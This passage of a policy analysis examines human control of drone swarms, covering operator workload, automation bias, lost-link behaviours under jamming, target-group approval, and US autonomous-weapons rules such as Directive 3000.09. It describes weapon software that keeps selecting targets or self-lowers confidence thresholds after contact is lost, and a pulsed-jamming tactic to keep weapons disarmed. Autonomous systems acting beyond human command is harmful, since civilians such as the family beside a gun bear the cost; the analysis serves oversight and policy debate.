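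The group then studied how many leaders a swarm needs. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), an algorithm chose leaders so that every robot was within a set number of "hops", or links between neighbouring robots, of a leader. For example, a line of nine drones needs three leaders if every drone must be within one hop of a leader, two if the limit is two hops, and one, in the middle, if the limit is four.

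The number of goals reached dropped a lot when each robot was guaranteed to be within two hops of a leader, rather than directly linked to one. The difference between two hops and three was not statistically significant. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014), in *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents*, extended the comparison to four hops and found the same pattern in a task where people moved a swarm to goal regions that appeared during the run.

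Findings differ on whether sensing errors do more damage under flooding than under consensus. They did in the experiment with multiple leaders, but Amraii and colleagues found that errors hurt both methods equally. In the experiment with multiple leaders, errors also caused people more trouble when there were fewer leaders.

In the experiment with dynamic leaders, people also steered just as well when they received restricted information about the swarm. This is encouraging for operators who must direct drones over a weak radio link, but it does not justify approving strikes with equally limited information. A person can send a swarm to the right field knowing only roughly where the swarm is, but needs a reasonably clear image to tell a gun from a lorry.

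### When to send the next command

In the fan-out formula, a machine left alone eventually does worse. With a swarm, leaving the drones alone for a while can improve the result, so it may be better to wait after one command before sending another. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* calls this effect *neglect benevolence* and defines it formally.

A swarm takes time to settle after a command. The drones that Verdoucq and colleagues flew, for example, took about 15 seconds to loosen their formation. If an operator told such a swarm to spread out and five seconds later told it to turn, the drones would start turning while they were still spreading out. Some could end up where neither command was meant to send them.

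In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had people guide a swarm in search of targets over a delayed link. The delay made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted the swarm's state helped to remove this difficulty. Operators used the time the swarm took to settle in two different ways, and both strategies worked equally well.

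In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues asked people to change a swarm's shape and compared their timing with the best possible timing. People learned to time their commands nearly as well as possible, especially when the display made the swarm's internal state easy to see. Timing a command is therefore at least partly a skill that training can improve.

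An operator could use the settling time to review targets, but an order to abort can't wait until the swarm has settled. Predictive displays can estimate where a drone is now from where it was two seconds ago, but they can't predict that a family has just walked up to a gun the swarm is about to strike.

### Automation bias and sudden takeovers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. An operator could easily develop this habit, because careful checking takes effort and usually finds no errors. If the leader drone's identifications are wrong 2% of the time, an operator who approves all of them will be right 49 times out of 50.

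Verbruggen warns that people who make the final decision to strike may still fail to assess the machine's recommendation critically, and that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Design can encourage deliberation, as in the Aegis naval weapon system, which requires a person to insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. The key makes it harder to approve a launch absent-mindedly, but it doesn't give the person any more information about the target.

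People sometimes catch the software's mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a DARPA event in which one person supervised a team of robots exploring tunnels. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex, so the same person might have caught fewer mistakes with more robots.

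A supervisor who notices a mistake still needs time to act on it. Verbruggen notes that supervising a machine is less tiring than controlling it directly but can be more boring, and that switching to direct control in an emergency is particularly difficult because the person first has to work out what is happening. Xu and colleagues describe two common failures. In the *out-of-the-loop problem*, a person who has been only loosely involved intervenes too late. In a *mode error*, the person is wrong about which mode the system is in, so it does something they did not expect.

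If a follower drone begins its dive 200 metres from a target at 20 metres per second, it will hit the target in ten seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds to understand what is wrong will be too late to stop it, however good the controls are.

One person cannot realistically take over a whole swarm by hand either. In FleetScape, a pilot could fly only one drone manually at a time while the others continued by themselves, and one pilot thought manual flying was a bad idea with 15 drones. An operator who took over one of eight diving followers would leave the other seven to continue their attacks. A single button that aborts all eight attacks would be more useful, because the operator could press it without knowing which drone had made the mistake, although this would sometimes call off seven good attacks to prevent one bad one.

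### Testing judgment as well as steering

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large group of robots, at least when software assigns the tasks and handles routine faults. They provide very little evidence about how many targets the same person could judge, because the participants were steering, inspecting, searching or keeping track of drones, and none of them had to decide whether an object was a lawful target.

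An experiment on that question would need guns, civilian lorries and decoys that the researchers had already identified. The software would recommend targets and be wrong in a known share of cases. Requests would sometimes arrive one a minute and sometimes eight in 40 seconds. The researchers would count the lorries that participants approved as targets and the guns that they rejected. A second group would judge the same images without recommendations, to show how much the software influenced people's decisions. The participants should be soldiers who had not helped to build the system.

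The result would be a limit on approvals per minute at a given error rate, which would be more useful than a limit on the number of drones.

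## What a swarm may do when it loses contact with its operator

When the radio link fails, the operator can no longer judge any targets. In the test case, the link fails at minute 12, with 18 minutes of the permitted period left. The swarm's behavior then depends on which link failed and how the drones were programmed to respond.

### Three links that can fail

A swarm with a leader drone can have three kinds of link: operator to leader, leader to followers, and follower to follower.

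| Link that fails | What stops working | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to leader | New orders, cancellations, and images for the operator | The leader can reassign targets or call off the attack, but only by rules it already carries |
| Leader to followers | New assignments, corrections and the leader's abort signal | The operator can redirect the leader, but the followers act on the last message they received |
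| Follower to follower | Auctions and relayed messages | The operator and the leader can change the orders of any follower they can still reach directly |

If only the link between the operator and the leader fails, the leader can still coordinate its followers. If follower 3 crashes, for example, the leader can send another drone to the gun follower 3 was assigned. But nobody can send the leader a warning that a family has taken shelter beside gun 4.

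The loss of the link between the leader and a follower is harder for the operator to notice than the loss of the operator's own link to the leader, because the console may still show a healthy connection. For example, the operator might cancel an attack on gun 4 and receive the leader's confirmation, but a follower behind a ridge might not receive the cancellation and attack anyway. Sending each cancellation directly from the operator to every drone would help, although one jammer might block both the direct signal and the leader's.

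The third link matters little if every order passes through the leader, but it matters a lot if the drones relay messages to one another, since an abort order might then reach five followers and miss three. If a cancellation is lost, the attack can go ahead and kill the people the order was meant to protect, whereas a lost auction bid at worst wastes a drone on a gun that another is already attacking.

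Links can also fail in only one direction. An operator who can only send can still abort the attack without seeing it, but one who can only receive can't stop it. A slow link may be no better than a broken one. If images arrive 30 seconds late and a dive takes 10 seconds, the operator sees the dive begin after the drone has hit. Designers therefore have to decide how long the delay must be before the drones treat the link as lost.

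Verbruggen notes that swarms have less bandwidth and longer delays than other robotic systems, and cites research concluding that in most situations operators can't expect reliable communication with every drone. Lost-link behaviour is therefore part of a swarm's normal operation, and a commander should expect to rely on it.

### Jamming and onboard autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming is a major reason drones in Ukraine carry more software. The Lieber Institute article cites IEEE Spectrum analysts who have documented a steady move towards onboard autonomy as electronic warfare cuts the link between operator and drone. Remote piloting fails first under jamming, so both sides have a reason to build drones that rely less on remote piloting.

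How much these drones decide after losing contact is less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The same article says the Spider's Web drones had software that could prioritise targets as well as finish the flight. That goes further than Malyuk's account, in which each pilot was assigned one specific aircraft to attack.

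The evidence that jamming encourages autonomy is fairly good, but the claim about the V2U comes from an enemy intelligence service and concerns what the weapon can do. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led to a similar dispute. Government forces there had reportedly used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Wreckage can show what a drone's software could do, but often not whether a person had marked the target before the link failed.

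### Five lost-link behaviours

| Behaviour | Where human authority lies | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return | With the commander, who decided before launch that the swarm would attack only under supervision | The enemy can end the attack by jamming; the drones need enough battery to get home |
| Wait for contact | With the operator, if contact returns in time | Battery, exposure to enemy fire, and delay |
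| Abandon the attack and land or crash | With the commander, as for return | The drones as well as the attack |
| Finish only approved targets | With the operator, whose earlier choice nobody can now revise | Low if the targets stay put, high if they move |
| Go on selecting targets within preset limits | With whoever set the limits; software chooses the objects | Fewest missed targets, but more mistakes, possibly including attacks on friendly troops |

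Returning is the most cautious option for a reusable drone, but it may lead the enemy to the launch site. Many attack drones are built for one-way flights and carry a live warhead, so the cautious option for them is usually to abandon the attack and come down in an empty area.

Waiting only postpones the decision. If the followers have 15 minutes of battery left at minute 12, they must do something else by minute 27, and a designer has to specify what. That next step matters more than the wait, because "wait, then abandon" leaves the operator to decide whether any attack happens, while "wait, then attack" gives the operator only a short time to object.

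Existing weapons use the last two behaviours. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could lose the data link and still pursue a target the operator had selected. The radar-hunting Harpy is designed to keep selecting targets.

In the test case, a swarm that returned would leave the guns firing and the family beside gun 4 unharmed. A swarm that finished its approved targets might destroy all eight guns and kill the family. If it went on selecting targets, it might also attack civilian trucks.

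Someone other than the commander may choose between these behaviours. Verbruggen contrasts the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems. For Aegis, commanders write a doctrine for each new mission that limits how the crew may use the weapon in particular situations. Patriot operators choose from pre-programmed modes on a display. One interpretation is that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers. Lost-link behaviour could be set in either way. If the factory setting is "finish approved targets" and the commander doesn't know it, an engineer has in effect decided that the attack will continue.

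### The US rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, ruled out the fifth behaviour for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It required engineers to design these weapons so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they do not select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

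The rule did not require a drone to return or stop, and it allowed the weapon to attack targets an operator had already selected. It did not cover autonomous weapons. In practice, a weapon had to comply to avoid review by three senior officials, who could approve one that fell outside the rule.

The sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. Other parts of the 2023 text partly serve the same purpose. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, whether or not it has a communications link. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes normally needs senior approval. A swarm that attacks listed guns while in contact, but has a mode for choosing its own targets when jammed, would therefore normally need that approval.

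Engineers must also design the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the addition of area, since the earlier version mentioned only time. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the attack or "obtain" further input from an operator before continuing, whereas the 2012 wording was "seek". The change is useful for lost links because a jammed drone can seek input just by transmitting a request, but it can't obtain input until an operator replies.

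But this requirement depends on whether the swarm breaks its limits, not on whether it loses contact. In the test case, the swarm would not have to stop at minute 12, because it could still finish inside the box and within the 30 minutes. It would have to stop at minute 30 if it still had no link.

The 2023 text still requires senior review for a swarm that selects its own targets, but it no longer has a rule written specifically for lost contact. Testers could easily check the old rule by switching off the radio and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new. That rule also governed how the weapon behaved, whereas the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage.

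The 2023 version of the directive may be out of date. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

### Does approval of a group cover vehicles that join it?

Suppose a ninth gun joins the battery at minute 15. It is arguably an approved target if the operator approved "the battery", whatever it consists of, but it is not one if the operator approved eight particular objects.

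The 2023 directive favours the narrower reading. It allows an operator to select a "specific target group", which it defines as a discrete group, and a group that takes in every new arrival is hardly discrete. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

Just Security considers a case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside a fixed area. According to Just Security, this hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval. It calls on the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a target group must be.

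Software makes the problem worse because it usually recognises types of object, not individuals. A follower can tell gun 3 from a new arrival only by its position or by having tracked it continuously. If three of the eight guns it was ordered to destroy drive away and three others arrive, the swarm still counts eight. It would then be following a class order to destroy any eight guns in the box, although nobody gave that order.

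A stricter rule would let a follower attack only an object at an approved position, or one that the swarm has kept in view since the approval. This would work well against towed guns in pits but much less well against self-propelled guns, whose crews often move soon after firing and could escape by driving under trees. That is a real military disadvantage, but without this rule the operator's list stops limiting the attack as soon as the guns move.

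A civilian truck that parks among the guns is not an approved target on any reading, though it is still in danger.

### How quickly an approval ages

The operator in the test case used an image that was ten minutes old. A truck at 40 km/h covers about 6.7 km in that time, so it could have been well outside the four-kilometre box when the camera took the image and have crossed the whole box since.

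A simple model gives an idea of how fast such an image loses its value. Suppose that a civilian truck is beside a given gun 10% of the time, in visits lasting ten minutes on average, and that the image shows no truck there. The chance that a truck is there *t* minutes later is

10% × (1 − e^(−*t*/9))

if arrivals and departures are random. The table applies this to the test case, assuming that the operator approved the attack just before minute 0.

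| Moment | Age of the image | Distance a truck covers at 40 km/h | Chance that a truck is now beside the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 6.7% |
| Minute 12, when the link fails | 22 minutes | 14.7 km | 9.1% |
| Minute 30 | 40 minutes | 26.7 km | 9.9% |

By minute 12, the image is only slightly more informative than knowing that trucks are there 10% of the time. A new image 15 seconds before the dive would reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

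The approval was therefore already out of date when the link failed, and the operator could then no longer renew it. A designer who worries only about lost contact could miss that a swarm with a perfect link is no safer if nobody looks at a newer image.

The two judgments behind the approval also go out of date at different speeds. The judgment that an object is a gun can stay true for hours if the gun is dug in, but the judgment that nobody is near it can become false within a minute. According to the Lieber Institute article, Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, argues that human decisions stop being meaningful if people don't know how current their information was. A console could help by showing the age of the image beside the button that approves the attack.

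### Limits in place of contact

An operator who expects to lose contact can set limits in advance on time, area and target type. All three reduce the harm a mistake can do, but jamming affects some more than others.

A time limit is the most dependable limit because a drone can carry its own clock. The limit can also shorten when contact is lost. For example, the operator might allow attacks for 30 minutes while in contact but have every approval expire five minutes after contact fails. In the test case, the swarm would then stop attacking at minute 17 instead of minute 30.

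An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the radio link will probably jam satellite navigation too. If the drone's position error then grows by 50 metres a minute, it could reach 900 metres after 18 minutes. To be sure of staying inside a square box 4 kilometres across, the drone would have to keep its estimated position at least 900 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 2.2 kilometres across, or about 30% of the original area.

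Limits on target type are only as reliable as the software's ability to tell the target from everything else. They are more reliable for radars than for guns, which a camera can confuse with lorries. Smoke and decoys make these limits less reliable.

None of these limits would protect the family beside gun 4, because the family is inside the box, within the permitted time, and next to a real gun. Preset limits can replace some of the operator's advance decisions about what to attack, but not the operator's ability to learn something new and change the order. A designer could add a condition that makes a follower break off if its camera detects people or unlisted vehicles near the target. This would partly make up for the loss of contact, provided the camera can see the people and the enemy doesn't protect the guns by parking empty cars beside them.

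### When the link comes back

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a loitering munition that has lost its data link and reliable navigation and has correctly restricted what its software may do. It then receives one clean position update, or the link returns for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission at once, an enemy can influence when the weapon is allowed to fire by switching the jamming on and off.

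Oktenli proposes that software should remove permissions immediately but restore them slowly. Thermostats use a similar principle, switching on at one temperature and off at a higher one to avoid switching back and forth repeatedly. Before restoring a weapon's permissions, the software might require good evidence that persists for some time, confirmation from an independent source, or fresh input from the operator. The renewed permission would lapse if the evidence behind it changed, for example because the drone had lost track of the target. Testers would use pulses of interference to see whether the weapon regained permission too early.

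One objection is that an enemy could then jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged would turn uncertainty into permission to attack. The weapon should also keep some abilities while out of contact, such as navigating, tracking a target and relaying data, and might still attack certain kinds of target that several onboard sensors confirm.

This is a sensible answer, but Oktenli underestimates how easily an enemy could exploit slow recovery. If the software requires 30 seconds of unbroken contact, one short burst of jamming every 29 seconds is enough to keep the weapon disarmed. Such bursts are cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Allowing attacks on targets that onboard sensors confirm makes jamming less effective, but a commander then has to accept attacks without fresh human input. The article is also a proposal without experimental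 results, and it leaves the exact thresholds to each mission.

A three-second connection is too short for an operator to review a new image but long enough to deliver an abort order. The swarm could therefore check for abort orders first whenever it briefly regains contact, without treating the contact as renewed approval.

### "Find, Fix, Finish" without a link

For at least a decade, the American military has wanted weapons that can cooperate despite jamming. In DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), drones recommended actions to a supervisor and relied on that person's approval when contact allowed. In tests in 2020 and 2021, the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme linked small bombs that exchanged information after release and could switch targets within rules that planners had loaded before the flight.

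The current effort, Swarm Forge, does not specify which of these it requires. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office invited proposals for it on 16 March 2026. The office's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) asks companies to demonstrate at least four drones, with control software that works across several manufacturers, while communications are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. It focuses on the "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", which means locating a target, establishing exactly where it is, and attacking it. It also places these systems under "meaningful human command" but does not define the phrase.

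The two aims are compatible if "command" means that a commander sets the area, time and kind of target before launch, and the swarm then finds and attacks its own targets, as in the fifth lost-link behaviour. They are also compatible if the swarm finds and tracks targets while out of contact but waits for a person's approval before it attacks. "End-to-end" suggests the first reading, though "intermittent" may allow the second. A company could satisfy the wording with either design, but in the test case only the second would let the operator reject a truck.

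DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that the Pentagon also wants "minimal operator intervention", decentralized control, and the ability to adjust "confidence thresholds and classification types" during a mission. A confidence threshold is how certain an identification must be before the software treats an object as a target.

If only the operator can adjust the threshold, it stays where the operator last set it when the link fails. If the software can adjust it by itself, a swarm that finds few targets might lower its threshold from 95% to 80% and begin treating objects it is less sure about as guns. This would put more objects at risk without any change in the commander's order. DefenseScoop describes these adjustments as "in-field learning" but also mentions "dynamic operator control" of target recognition, so the requirements could fit either arrangement.

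### False assumptions of control

The guidance for the Orchestrator challenge, as quoted by Breaking Defense, requires the software to work under intermittent connectivity. It must also show operators realistically what communications they have and what the vehicles are doing autonomously, "preventing false assumptions of control".

Suppose the operator learns about the family at minute 13, one minute after the link fails, and cancels gun 4. If the console accepts the order and crosses the gun off the map, the operator will think the family is safe. If the console shows that no drone has received the cancellation, the operator still can't control the swarm but has a reason to try something else, such as asking another unit to relay the order, moving a transmitter, or warning anyone who can reach the family.

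A single "connected" light would not be enough, because the operator can be in contact with the leader while the leader has lost contact with its followers. The console would need to show which drones have confirmed a cancellation, when each drone was last in contact, and what its software will do if no more messages arrive. It should also mark estimated positions as estimates. If position reports are half a minute late, as they were for one OFFSET commander, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will have moved 600 metres.

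The guidance adds that the orchestrator may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. If it stays on the operator's console, a lost link cuts it off from the drones, which are left with the tasks they already have. If it runs on the leader drone, it can keep turning the operator's last order into new tasks. It could then interpret an order to respond to "threats" differently when the first civilian truck appears at minute 20, and the operator could not see or correct the change.

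## What national military policies require

Government policy limits who may allow a leader drone to go on choosing targets after it loses contact. The United States issued the first national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The directive does not mention swarms, leader drones or followers, so applying it to them means working from its general definitions.

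### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. This includes weapons that an operator can override, which the department's directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

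Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator must still decide which targets or groups of targets to attack.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its users intend, so one drone could fit both. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise targets and coordinate as a hunter-killer swarm. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, so the military would be using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A changed setting or a new order could therefore move the same swarm from one category to the other.

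### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

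The words "human in the loop" don't appear in the directive, and Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, says the drafters left them out on purpose. He calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop. Many people believe it does, and in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

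Horowitz describes human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable. In one example, a future air-to-air missile is used where jamming blocks communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then looks for a target with its own recognition software, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, both made before the missile finds a target.

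The one exception Horowitz names is nuclear weapons, for which American policy does require a human in the loop.

Horowitz is a very good authority on what the directive requires, but not necessarily on whether those requirements are sufficient. In the test case, the operator's approval before minute 0 would probably count as human judgment, even though the image was ten minutes old and nobody could revise the approval after minute 12. The directive sets no maximum age for the information behind an approval. But if the operator didn't know the image was old, the decision was arguably not an informed one.

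Horowitz expects autonomous weapons to be easier to justify against ships and aircraft than on a crowded battlefield, and he considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest cases. The same swarm might therefore be acceptable at sea but not in an area that civilian trucks can enter.

Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to test. The controls must show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. They must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console that showed the leader's status but not the followers' would have trouble meeting the feedback requirement, since the followers carry out the attack.

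### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon's design allows human judgment, accounts for the risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has passed a legal review. Horowitz describes this as a simple checklist of rules that already apply to every weapon.

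Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are several kinds of operator-supervised defence, including weapons that protect deployed drones by attacking enemy equipment. Escort drones that shoot down interceptors attacking a swarm could therefore be exempt. However, an operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. On a strict reading, escorts that kept fighting when no operator could reach them would not qualify.

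The senior review also comes fairly late, starting only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. A demonstration such as the one in Florida would not need it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The directive itself applies to design and testing as well as use, so Horowitz's claim that nothing in it limits research, prototypes or experiments is a little too strong.

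The directive comes closest to addressing the special problems of swarms when it requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers may also have to examine each new "operating state" of a weapon after a change to its software, which could be a very large job. If each of the nine drones in the test case is either working or lost, the swarm has 512 possible states, and differences in which links are up would add more. Testers would have to group these states or sample them.

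It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these requirements. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

### Is a swarm with an approved target group semi-autonomous?

In the test case, the operator approves a battery of eight guns as the target, and the leader drone divides the guns among the followers. The battery is much like the tank formation that the directive gives as an example of a specific target group.

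This swarm is arguably semi-autonomous because a person selected the group of targets, and the definition allows a weapon to attack a group. The leader only prioritises targets and times the attacks, which the directive permits. If three followers crash, the leader has to choose which five guns to attack, but still from among the targets that a person selected.

The case against relies on the directive's definition of target selection, which covers identifying "an individual target" as well as a group. The leader drone identifies an individual target when it sends follower 3 to gun 5, so arguably the operator selected the battery but software selected each gun.

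The first reading fits the text better. Any weapon that attacks a group has to attack particular members of it, so under the second reading the words "specific target groups" would have almost no effect. The concern behind the second reading is real, though. If gun 2 stands beside a farmhouse, the choice of gun and drone affects civilians, and the directive lets software make that choice.

Deciding what counts as the weapon is harder. The directive refers readers to a military dictionary for the definition of "weapon system" and doesn't specify whether a swarm of nine drones is one weapon or nine. The distinction matters little if the operator has approved the eight guns as targets, because every follower then attacks something a person selected.

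An order to attack any artillery in the box changes the assessment considerably. The leader might carry only a camera and a radio, in which case the directive would exempt it as an unarmed platform. The leader only selects targets and the followers only engage them, so none of the nine drones is clearly an autonomous weapon when assessed individually.

Under the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the follower drones aren't semi-autonomous, because no operator selected their targets. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the leader drone can't count as one.

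Treating the whole swarm as one weapon solves this, and it is the more sensible reading, since the point of the definitions is to establish whether a person chose the target. On that reading, the orders discussed earlier would probably fall into these categories:

| Order | Who selects the targets | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy these eight guns" | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| "Destroy this battery", and the guns stay together | The operator, as a group | Semi-autonomous |
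| "Destroy this battery", and the guns scatter | Disputed | Unclear |
| "Destroy any artillery in the box" | Software | Autonomous |
| "Keep the battery from firing", with software free to choose what to attack | Software | Autonomous |

The third row describes the problem that Just Security raised with its example of a scattering tank formation. Just Security's critique is less convincing on broad categories. It infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad to count as a specific target group, but the directive already excludes general classes of target. The directive lacks a test for when a group of targets no longer counts as a particular group.

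Just Security also warns that autonomy may come to depend more on a network of connected platforms than on any single weapon, which would make definitions written for individual weapons harder to apply. A leader drone with eight followers is a small network of that kind. The Pentagon could address this with a one-sentence rule requiring reviewers to assess drones as a single weapon when the drones share targeting decisions.

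### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but doesn't specify whether senior review is one of them. It doesn't mention the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard.

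CSIS argues that the memorandum supports extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that directs drones, because it treats AI as a stack of layers and requires AI systems to be controllable. This support is rather weak. The memorandum uses the idea of a stack mainly to discuss security and foreign technology, and never to classify weapons. The controllability requirement is more relevant. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a swarm that nobody can reach after minute 12 does not meet the requirement.

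The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which troops depend. A company that supplied an orchestrator could still object to its use for choosing targets, but could not keep a technical means of stopping that use. Limits on delegated targeting would then depend even more on the Pentagon's own rules.

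Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict American access, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

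This concern is realistic for swarms with a leader, because an enemy who shifted the leader's calculated position could send every follower to the wrong place at once, possibly an allied village. Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. They included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

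Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it fields. Horowitz still thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans have a central role in decisions about force.

No new version appeared to be public in early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, which could contain additional guidance.

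### What the Senate committee proposed

A directive is easier to change than a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which sets military policy and authorizes spending. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's use of such weapons but adds conditions.

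The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision with that aim, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, but several of its requirements are more specific than the directive's.

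| Requirement in the Senate draft | Difficulty for a swarm with a leader |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | One person may not be able to follow eight attacks at once |
| The system has a method of intervention or termination | The method may stop working when the link fails |
| Fail-safes enable manual control | One pilot cannot fly eight diving drones by hand |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Data from the leader may not show what the followers are doing |
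| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | The drones that hold the records may blow up |

The requirement for records could change how engineers design swarms. A one-way attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits the target, so it would first have to transmit a record of why it selected that target. A leader drone that assigns every target can keep a single log, but enemy fire may destroy the leader and the log with it. If the drones assign targets by auction, investigators might need every drone's bids and messages to find out why one drone attacked a particular gun. A practical solution would be for each drone to copy a short record to several others and to the operator whenever a link is available.

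The wording on intervention leaves open whether an abort button is good enough if jamming can block it. It more likely is, because a stricter rule would prevent most attacks made while the drones are out of contact, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's wish to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under this reading, the rule would do little to protect the family beside gun 4.

The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

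The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It is unclear which of the Senate's requirements survived. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on test corridors for small drones and on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels. No section heading in its procurement or research titles mentions human judgment, intervention or target-selection records, but Congress often places such rules in other parts of the bill, so this is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped them.

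### A new command without a stated doctrine task

Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, could settle many questions the directive leaves open. For example, it could specify how old an image may be when an operator approves a strike, or whether a replacement leader drone takes over the old leader's targets.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the U.S. military's twelfth combatant command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth saying that autonomy and robotics have "enormous implications" for doctrine, among other things. But the announcement focused on buying unmanned systems faster and getting them to troops.

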